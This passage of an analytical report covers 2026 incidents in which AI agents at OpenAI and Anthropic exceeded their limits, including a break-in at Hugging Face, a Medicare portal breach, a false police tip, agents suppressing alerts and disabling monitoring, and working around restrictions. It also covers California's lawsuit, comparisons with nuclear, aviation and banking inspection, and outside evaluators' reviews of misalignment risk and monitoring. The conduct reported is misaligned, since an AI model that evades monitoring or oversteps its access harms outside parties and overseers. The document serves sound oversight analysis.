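| A gate | Tool-using training and tests of models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above may run only with monitoring of the model's reasoning | In force |
| A gate | Alignment tests for models that only staff will use, and set points for intervening during training | Under way |
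| An owner | Clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart | In preparation |
| A reporting line | Automatic alerts to researchers and security engineers | In force |
| A reporting line | Triggers for escalating an incident, based on its severity | In preparation |
| Only a technical control | Stronger isolation, removal of the shared software service from the test environment, more sensors, and automated attacks on OpenAI's own defenses | Partly in place |
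| Only a technical control | Training that rewards models for stopping when a task is broken or impossible | Under way |

OpenAI had made the most progress on the technical controls. Seven weeks after the restart, it was still preparing the rules about stopping and restarting, which would have mattered most on June 27 and July 7. The published plan also sets no deadline for telling the SSC about an incident. In the plan, OpenAI promises to clarify who decides about notifying affected outsiders, but not how soon they must do it.

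The September incident, in which an agent reached a public chatbot, tested some of these repairs. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, compared with the 54 days between the agents' first unauthorized internet access and the July 19 alarm. But staff then took hours to decide what to do and stop the run.

### The coalition's criticism

Not For Private Gain, the coalition that tracks OpenAI's restructuring, argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. Its strongest evidence is OpenAI's own timeline, especially the June 27 advice and the quick restart. It also quotes an OpenAI employee who admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". That admission is hard to reconcile with the technical report, which describes a rare and unexpected combination of events.

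The coalition wants OpenAI to disclose when the SSC heard about each incident and how it responded, and suggests using the annual public report that the restructuring agreements require. The coalition does not claim to know that the committee failed. Its request is modest, since a list of dates would not help attackers, and it would show whether the directors missed the warnings or never received them.

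OpenAI has also been criticized for gaps in its Frontier Governance Framework, the safety policy that California can penalize it for breaking. The framework mostly covers released models, and it omits the rule about halting development at the Critical level that appears in OpenAI's other safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. It is therefore weakest before release, the stage at which the July attack began.

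### California's lawsuit

State officials began asking questions soon after the attack. A multistate coalition wrote to OpenAI in early August demanding transparency, and Alabama opened its own investigation that month, Insurance Journal reports. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on September 29, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

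California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. No court has ruled on any of the claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The table separates what OpenAI has acknowledged from what the state still has to prove.

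| Subject | What OpenAI has acknowledged | What California alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Early warnings | Staff saw some signs in May, and a weak response contributed to the incident | OpenAI ignored or missed the signs and kept testing models it knew to be dangerous |
| Monitoring | Its reasoning monitors did not run on these tests | It misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight |
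| Other incidents | According to the complaint, it told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | The known attacks may be the "tip of the iceberg" |
| Internal rules | Some of its response processes needed clearer rules | It failed to comply with its own policies |
| Cause | Flawed training, missing safeguards and poor escalation | A culture that puts growth ahead of safety |
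| Cooperation | It says it has engaged constructively with the state | It withheld details and gave investigators mostly public material |

The figure of 80 is OpenAI's own count, and a "loss of control" need not be a cyberattack. Even so, it weakens the idea that July was an isolated event. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The complaint about fairness is reasonable, but it doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own safeguards.

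California wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court might count differently, for example by the number of people misled, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The request for a court order may be more important. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices, which could turn some of OpenAI's voluntary repairs into legal duties.

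The two named defendants are OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, whose board committee is supposed to oversee safety. Bonta, who brought the suit, helped negotiate that committee's powers in 2025. The case could force OpenAI to produce the committee's records.

### A health portal and a police tip line

OpenAI dealt with Hugging Face quickly once it understood what had happened. Two other incidents took much longer to reach the people affected.

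In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

OpenAI may have missed the Medicare breach until it searched its old records after July, in which case the three-month delay would be a monitoring failure. Or it may have known earlier and been slow to report it, which would be a failure of judgment about who deserves to know. On July 28, OpenAI stated that its review had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack, so either it had not yet found the Medicare breach, or it had found it and judged it less serious. The date on which staff first learned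 of the breach matters a lot because it would help show which failure occurred.

Anthropic's incidents were smaller. On October 9, the company reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

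In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

| Incident | When the agent acted | When the company noticed | When the affected party heard |
|---|---|---|---|
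| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19–20 | July 20, though it had already found and stopped the attack |
| Medicare portal | June | Unclear | September |
| Philadelphia police | July | Unclear | About two months later |

The police tip differs from the other cases because it involved Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2025. The model had passed its release review long before the tip, and it was far less capable than Anthropic's best model. Capability thresholds therefore do little to prevent this kind of mistake, which even a weak model can make when it has access to a live website and nobody is monitoring it.

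### What went wrong more than once

All three incidents arose outside the process of releasing a finished model to the public. The research model was never going to have a release review, and Haiku had already had one. To catch such incidents, a company would need to review the test each time staff connect a model to tools, including what the model can reach and who is watching. OpenAI's monitoring requirement is a step toward this.

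The Hugging Face case also strongly supports the charge that staff saw signs without understanding them. The other two cases support it less. For all outsiders know, nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic saw those incidents until long afterward. If so, the companies need better detection more than better escalation.

Late notice is clearest in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, but OpenAI could also have warned Hugging Face more than six weeks before the break-in. Agents were already using Hugging Face customers' exposed credentials on May 26, and OpenAI could have learned this if the team that noticed unauthorized internet access that month had looked into what the agents were doing online. Hugging Face instead had to discover and stop the attack without knowing who was behind it.

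### Is the system correcting itself?

Defenders of internal oversight can point to OpenAI's response. The company disclosed its role within a day or so of discovering it, brought in outside investigators, published an embarrassing timeline and paused some of its most valuable training. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. If the incidents really became rarer after June, the fixes may be working. But the Medicare case shows that an incident can take months to come out, so some from the autumn may still be unknown.

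The order of events weakens this defense. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement, so OpenAI could hardly have hidden its role for long. Three days after OpenAI's admission, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described the company's president, Greg Brockman, dodging journalists' questions while the investigation continued. OpenAI published its full account five weeks after the first, a reasonable time for a complicated investigation, but the pressure to publish it came largely from outside the company.

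A self-correcting system would have changed course on May 26, June 27 or July 5, when the damage was mostly inside OpenAI. On July 5 the company did repair the server, but it reconsidered how it trained, tested and supervised the agents only after another company had been harmed. Even then, the pressure to move on was strong. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI announced at the end of August, only days after publishing the technical report, that it had restarted its largest training run.

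The autumn incidents suggest that OpenAI is learning, but unevenly. In July, the company resumed testing about two days after a serious failure. In September, it halted far more than the affected run after a much less serious incident, in which an agent had only questioned a chatbot. In October, however, OpenAI disclosed that some internally deployed agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, the Associated Press reports. This is more worrying than another sandbox flaw because most of the repairs rely on monitoring.

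## How inspectors work in nuclear power, aviation and banking

A government inspector with a desk at OpenAI might have read the agents' message board in May and asked why the test was still running. The inspector might also have missed it, as inspectors in older industries have missed worse. Six questions help in judging any outside check:

1. Who chooses the inspector? A company that picks its own can pick a lenient one.
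2. Who pays, and can they stop paying?
3. What may the inspector see?
4. Does the inspector need the company's consent to enter?
5. Can the inspector's authority stop the work?
6. What does the public learn?

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear plants since 1978. Each plant has at least two of these resident inspectors. They visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs of important equipment, and check that the plant has fixed the problems it recorded. They also ask employees about safety concerns and sometimes inspect at night or on weekends, according to the NRC.

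Federal rules, which FindLaw reproduces, give inspectors "immediate unfettered access" to a nuclear plant, equivalent to a regular employee's, once they have identified themselves and met the security and radiation requirements. The plant must provide a rent-free office where nobody can watch or overhear the inspector. Its employees may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived.

The plants pay for most of this oversight. According to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), the agency must recover $818.8 million of its $971.5 million budget from the companies it regulates, and it bills them $337 per hour of professional staff time. The conflict of interest is limited because a plant can't withhold the fee or hire a more lenient inspector, though the industry can still lobby Congress for a smaller agency.

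Inspectors usually live near the plant and see the same people every day for years, which is a greater threat to their independence. They must disclose any earlier relationships with plant staff, and the NRC discourages them from attending social events with plant employees. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* also requires them to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site. A manager should watch each inspector at work once a year and must record in the annual performance review whether the inspector is objective, meaning neither partial nor hostile to the plant.

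Inspectors could also stay at one plant for only seven years until September 2025, when the Commission approved a ten-year limit because it had trouble filling the jobs (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). Inspectors can learn more about a plant in the extra three years, but they may also get used to its faults.

### From a finding to a shutdown order

When something goes wrong at a plant, inspectors look for the poor work behind it. If a pump fails because the maintenance instructions were bad, the finding is about the instructions. The inspector first decides whether the problem is more than minor. If it is, the NRC gives it a color, where possible by estimating how much it raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor's core. The table combines the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) with its *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), which sets out the agency's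 responses.

| Color | Added chance of core damage per year | Usual response to one such finding |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 | The plant fixes the problem, and routine inspections continue |
| White | Up to 1 in 100,000 | An extra inspection reviews the plant's analysis of the cause |
| Yellow | Up to 1 in 10,000 | A broader inspection, then usually a public meeting with a senior regional official |
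| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | A deep inspection that includes the plant's safety culture, a meeting with the Commission, and possibly a shutdown order |

Inspectors can normally settle a Green finding themselves, while a panel of officials reviews anything that looks more serious. The NRC aims to reach a final grade within 255 days. It can act sooner if the danger is urgent, and it must order a shutdown if it loses confidence that the plant can protect the public. The agency publishes its assessments and responses, except for some security information.

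In 2026 the NRC stopped counting a White finding against a plant that discovers the problem itself, although inspectors still check the repair. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains that the agency wants to encourage plants to look for such problems. The change seems sensible for moderate faults, because a plant that expects to be punished for every problem it finds has a reason not to look.

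### The hole in Davis-Besse's reactor

On March 5, 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel liner, which was not designed to contain pressure, held back the reactor's high-pressure water. The workers found the hole by chance, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*.

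There had been plenty of signs. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* lists filters clogged with acid and particles of corroded metal, deposits on the air coolers, and large deposits on the lid. A 2004 report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, includes a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid that the resident inspector saw during a refueling shutdown in 2000, two years before the discovery. The inspector already had the evidence and needed to recognize what it meant, so better access would not have helped.

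An NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable. It blamed the agency, the plant and the industry for failing to follow up properly on relevant experience, including experience at other reactors.

The NRC had also hesitated to use its power. In late 2001, worried about cracked nozzles at similar reactors, its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for inspection by December 31. The owner, FirstEnergy, objected, and the agency let the reactor run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that the cost to FirstEnergy had strongly influenced that decision. The company had misled the agency about its earlier inspections of the lid, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

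The Davis-Besse plant stayed shut for two years. The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The NRC was not satisfied until 2009 that FirstEnergy had fixed the organizational problems behind the incident.

The NRC currently tells its resident inspectors not to track minor issues or look for trends in them, presumably to keep them focused on serious risks and leave the rest to the plant. This rule fits poorly with what happened at Davis-Besse, where several minor issues, such as a clogged filter, together pointed to a hole in the reactor.

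The NRC is also inspecting less. On March 25, 2026, it voted for changes that, with earlier ones, cut routine inspection hours by 38% while keeping two resident inspectors at each plant. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies this by citing better performance since 2000 and inspections that rarely find anything. That reasoning doesn't apply to inspections of how well plants find and fix their own problems, which Morgan Lewis notes produced the most findings of all. NRC staff had proposed folding the team inspection in this area into smaller yearly checks. The Commission kept it but reduced it from every two years to every three and from four inspectors to two.

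In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (Nilsen, 2026), an NRC employee said of the plants, "We have found stuff the plants did not find." Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the NRC, pointed to Japan, where "self-inspections" overlooked safety problems before the Fukushima meltdown. According to *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), the NRC has ordered a review of the combined effect of its changes and can restore inspections if safety declines significantly. But the NRC considered the Davis-Besse plant a good performer until 2002, so the record may not show a decline until it is well advanced.

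### Boeing employees who check for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design, but it has too few engineers to examine every part, so it delegates much of the work to manufacturers. Under a system that dates from 2005, a manufacturer's own employees review designs, witness tests and sign approvals on the FAA's behalf. Around the time of the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing had about 1,500 such employees, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them.

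Delegation helps because the people who know a design best are well placed to find its flaws. But it works only if they can report those flaws freely and the FAA knows which parts it should review itself. Investigators found that neither condition was met on the 737 MAX.

In both crashes, flight software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. During development, Boeing had raised the amount the software could move the tail's control surface at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. In October 2019 a panel of aviation regulators from ten jurisdictions concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for checking it were adequate.

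In September 2020, the House of Representatives' transportation committee published its own report, which described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software misfired. The pilot found the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the session, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. The committee also published an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of the employees in this role who responded said they had felt undue pressure and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

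Congress reformed the system in December 2020. The FAA now approves each employee a manufacturer selects for this work, assigns advisers to them, and can fine managers who interfere. Before it delegates approval of a critical new design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. These are good changes, but Boeing still employs the people who do this work. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing had made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions.

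The reforms focused on design, but the door-plug accident of January 2024 happened because bolts were left out at the factory. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, admitted afterward that the agency had been too hands-off and had relied too much on auditing paperwork. He put more inspectors in the factories of Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems, and the FAA capped Boeing's 737 MAX production at 38 a month. It raised the cap to 42 only in October 2025.

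The production limit was probably the FAA's most effective tool. It cost Boeing money every month until the company improved, without grounding planes that were safe to fly. By comparison, the FAA proposed fines of only $3.1 million in September 2025 for hundreds of alleged safety violations around the time of the accident. The FAA alleged that one Boeing employee had pressed a colleague with delegated FAA authority to approve a 737 MAX that the colleague had found noncompliant, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. A law had banned such pressure about three years earlier.

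That same month the FAA again let Boeing issue some of the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, a task it had taken away from the company in 2019. The FAA resumed delegating the work because it had found no practical alternative.

### Bank examiners and secret grades

The largest American banks have government examiners assigned to them all year, often with offices inside the bank. Other banks get a full examination every 12 to 18 months. Examiners can read a bank's records and question its staff without asking permission.

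Bank examiners grade a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, the quality of its loans and other assets, its management, earnings, access to cash, and exposure to market changes. The grades are confidential, and even the bank may not disclose them. Secrecy makes sense in banking because a bad grade could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, which might destroy a bank that could have recovered. Banks may also be more candid with examiners who keep their secrets. But secrecy also means outsiders can't put pressure on a badly graded bank or easily tell whether the examiners are doing their job.

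Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, a day after customers withdrew $42 billion. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and most of its deposits exceeded the limit for government insurance. Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, published a review by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, along with examiners' letters that are normally confidential.

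Barr found two failures. First, examiners had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was. They graded its access to cash as satisfactory, and they were slow to challenge its handling of interest rates, even though its own models had shown it breaking its internal limits on and off for years. The bank's managers responded to one bad result by changing the model's assumptions, which made the risk look smaller.

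The second failure was slow action on problems the examiners did find. When the bank collapsed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. In late 2021 examiners criticized its planning for a shortage of cash. In May 2022 they criticized its board, its risk management and its internal audit. That summer they lowered its management grade and began preparing an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing the problems. They had not finished the agreement when the bank failed more than six months later.

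These failures need different remedies. Better training or more data might have helped examiners understand the interest rate risk sooner. The bank needed deadlines for resolving the 31 findings and a penalty for missing them, such as a ban on further growth. The NRC's table of responses is better in this respect because a serious grade automatically brings more inspections.

Barr also blamed a change in culture after 2018, when staff felt they needed more evidence before acting against a bank. He favored tougher regulation, so this part of his review deserves some caution. But Congress's auditors separately concluded that supervisors had not escalated their concerns in time.

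### The six tests applied

| Test | Nuclear power | Aviation | Banking | Internal oversight at AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspector? | The NRC | The FAA chooses its own staff; Boeing selects delegated employees, subject to FAA approval | The regulator | Mostly the company |
| Who pays? | Plants, through compulsory fees | Mostly aviation taxes for FAA staff; Boeing for delegated employees | Banks' compulsory fees, or the Federal Reserve's own income | The company |
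| What may the inspector see? | The plant and its safety records | Factories and design data, though the FAA may not know what to ask for | The bank's records and staff | Whatever management or the board allows |
| Does entry need consent? | No | No | No | Yes, in effect |
| Can the inspector's authority stop work? | Yes, by ordering a shutdown | Yes, by grounding planes or limiting production | Yes, by restricting the bank or, in the worst case, having it closed | Sometimes; OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release |
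| What does the public learn? | Most findings, grades and responses | Safety orders and major penalties, but little of the design evidence | Formal orders, but no grades and few findings | What the company chooses, plus what state law requires |

The AI column describes the usual case, with some exceptions. Two attorneys general negotiated the powers of OpenAI's safety committee, so the company can't simply abolish those powers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can order an outside review. But neither the committee nor the trust can send someone into the company's offices with a legal right to see everything an employee sees.

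Nuclear power, aviation and banking pass most of these tests and still had serious failures. Inspectors therefore need more than legal powers, although without them they depend on the company's goodwill.

### Where the comparison holds

The comparison works best for human problems, which don't depend much on the technology. One OpenAI team saw the agents' message board in late May. On June 27, on-call staff traced an alarm to the same board and advised that the test could continue. Like the inspector at Davis-Besse, these employees had seen important evidence without recognizing its importance. Both cases suggest showing odd observations to people from several specialties, because a chemist might have worried about the acid sooner than a generalist did.

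Approvals can also rest on an outdated description of the product. The FAA did not keep up with the changes to MCAS, and in September 2026 OpenAI's reviewers relied on a safety case based on the false assumption that a model could not reach the internet. An inspector may catch such a mistake by testing the current system, but probably not by reading the file.

AI companies most resemble Boeing in relying on their own employees for safety checks. These employees know the models better than any outsider, but they depend on the company for pay and promotion. An AI company could easily copy the 2016 Boeing survey. If four in ten safety reviewers reported undue pressure, the directors would learn of a problem that test scores don't measure. The shareholder lawsuit after the door-plug accident shows that a board can meet its legal duty while such problems continue.

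### Where it fails

An AI inspector would have far fewer settled standards to apply. The NRC can estimate that a fault raised the chance of core damage by 1 in 100,000 because engineers have studied the same basic reactor designs for decades and know how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for an AI agent with an unmonitored internet connection. An inspector could still check whether monitoring was on, who had approved a restart, and whether the safety case matched the system. Several of the failures in 2026 were matters of fact like these, so inspection could be useful before anyone knows how to measure the danger.

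A nuclear reactor can't operate without a license, and a bank needs a charter. American law requires neither for training an AI model, so an inspector who found something alarming at an AI developer would have no license to suspend.

A harder problem is that AI changes too fast for the NRC's schedules. American reactors are about 42 years old on average, so an engineering inspection every three years may be reasonable for them, but three years before December 2026, OpenAI's best model was a version of GPT-4. The NRC would also take too long to grade a finding. If an inspector had discovered on May 26, 2026, that OpenAI's agents had reached the internet, a final grade 255 days later would have arrived on February 5, 2027. In the meantime, the agents broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI released Astra. Inspectors who work on site every day suit AI better than periodic visits do, but they would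 need authority to pause something before grading it.

The shortage of experts may be the hardest obstacle to overcome. The NRC recruits from the Navy's nuclear program, the industry and universities, and trains its inspectors extensively. But Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and added 59, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). An AI inspectorate would have to recruit from a much younger field, where many of the best-qualified people work for the companies it would inspect, used to work for them, or could earn far more by joining them.

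Strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude some of those people, while loose ones would repeat the FAA's difficulties with Boeing. A government could train generalists, who would be good at checking logs and approvals, and pair them with a few specialists. It would need the specialists for evidence like the message board, which OpenAI's own staff came across twice without understanding it.

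## Outside auditors, embedded evaluators and government powers over AI companies

A few small nonprofits employ many of the outsiders who could have understood that message board. In 2026, AI companies began letting some of these outsiders read reports the companies had written, and later work in company offices. This access was voluntary, and the companies had to agree to its terms.

### Reviews by invitation

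METR has evaluated models for Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies for years. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for this work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though the companies give it access to their models and free use of them. A company that dislikes a review therefore can't reduce METR's income, but it can withdraw the model access that an evaluator needs as much as funding.

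The early terms gave companies a lot of control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Participating companies could redact material or withdraw silently, so readers could not tell whether a fifth company had joined and dropped out. In June, METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. About two weeks later, agents running on that model took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

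METR's review of October 20 tested a company's whole argument for safety. Anthropic's August Risk Report is 186 pages long, and one section covers the danger that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on several claims:

- The models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning they could not do much harm unnoticed.
- The misbehavior Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to cause much damage.
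- Severe misalignment that runs through a model's behavior without Anthropic knowing is very unlikely.
- If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, there is a fair chance that monitoring and other safeguards would prevent it.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk had been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the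 public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because limited capability is the one part of the argument that weakens with every new model. Once models are capable enough, Anthropic will have to rely on its alignment training and monitoring, which METR found the least convincing parts of the argument.

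Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. To its credit, it did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions after hearing its comments. But even an unused veto can influence reviewers. The review also depended on Anthropic's own account of its evidence, so the reviewers could find weak reasoning more easily than missing facts.

Reviews like this have had some effect. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion of an earlier Anthropic report about automated AI research but found the evidence inadequate, and it expected the company to revise the public version. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but said Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by July 15. Anthropic still decides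 whether the threshold has been crossed, but an outsider's opinion is valuable because companies have an obvious reason to decide that a threshold is still some way off.

### METR's desks at Anthropic

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a company for a time, with access to its internal systems or staff. Dario Amodei promised on September 12 to bring in such evaluators. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access".

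Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same systems its own risk assessors have, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks. But METR's other researchers are not allowed to see the team's work, even if they are also studying Anthropic. The restriction protects trade secrets but makes it hard for the six to ask their METR colleagues for help.

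The publication terms are much better than those of the October review. Anthropic can't veto what METR writes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in a few narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic did not offer all of these terms at once. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish.

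These terms apply only to METR. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterward.

A separate METR project shows how much redactions can matter. Four researchers spent 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, under an arrangement that predated the embedded team. They concluded that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the researchers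 had found most informative. METR was free to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risk METR had described. The argument is reasonable, but accepting it means trusting METR's judgment of evidence that hardly anyone else can see. It also weakened somewhat later in November, when OpenAI published richer data about its own pace of research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a much smaller effect.

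Any future evaluator should insist on the right to disclose redactions. Without it, METR would have had to publish a confident conclusion with little visible support, and readers would not have known why so little was shown.

Independence is harder to secure. During the project, one of the report's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR has since changed its policy to require anyone in that position to step aside, Mother Jones reports, and no METR employee held Anthropic stock at the time. But METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of that standard, but it can't do this work without Anthropic's cooperation.

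The team of six also can't read everything. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the team will spend most of its capacity keeping up with Anthropic's documents. He suggests judging the program by whether the team grows as the models become more capable, which is a good test even though his firm sells security work.

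### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI first hosted embedded evaluators during the Hugging Face crisis. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. They were accompanied on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so. The researchers did not check whether OpenAI's later fixes worked.

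The separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack was also brief, and it needed more time. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher, had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they used AI agents for much of the analysis of what other AI agents had done. Greenblatt described the results of this analysis as often incomplete, wrong or overconfident.

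After Anthropic's announcement in September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-like access. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. The table draws on Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the terms at length, and on ITPro.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
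| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; the scope of a broader study of monitoring is still under negotiation |
| Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that only staff use; an eight-week follow-up planned for early 2027 |
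| Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings | Training runs, to find and fix unwanted behavior | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

OpenAI approves in advance which of its staff Apollo may talk to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. None of the four organizations can read the company's internal Slack messages. In many cases, OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams.

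Apollo's publication terms are better. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. However, it can't publish something it learned from talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week in October and OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can't publish the engineer's account without other proof. It may still report the refusal, which gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate.

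Critics quickly pointed out that this is not employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told public radio that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and asked people to imagine an employee who had no Slack and could talk only to approved coworkers. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

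The critics are right that OpenAI's terms don't match what Altman promised in September. But the new agreements are a clear improvement on the summer, when outside researchers could not even disclose that OpenAI had redacted their work.

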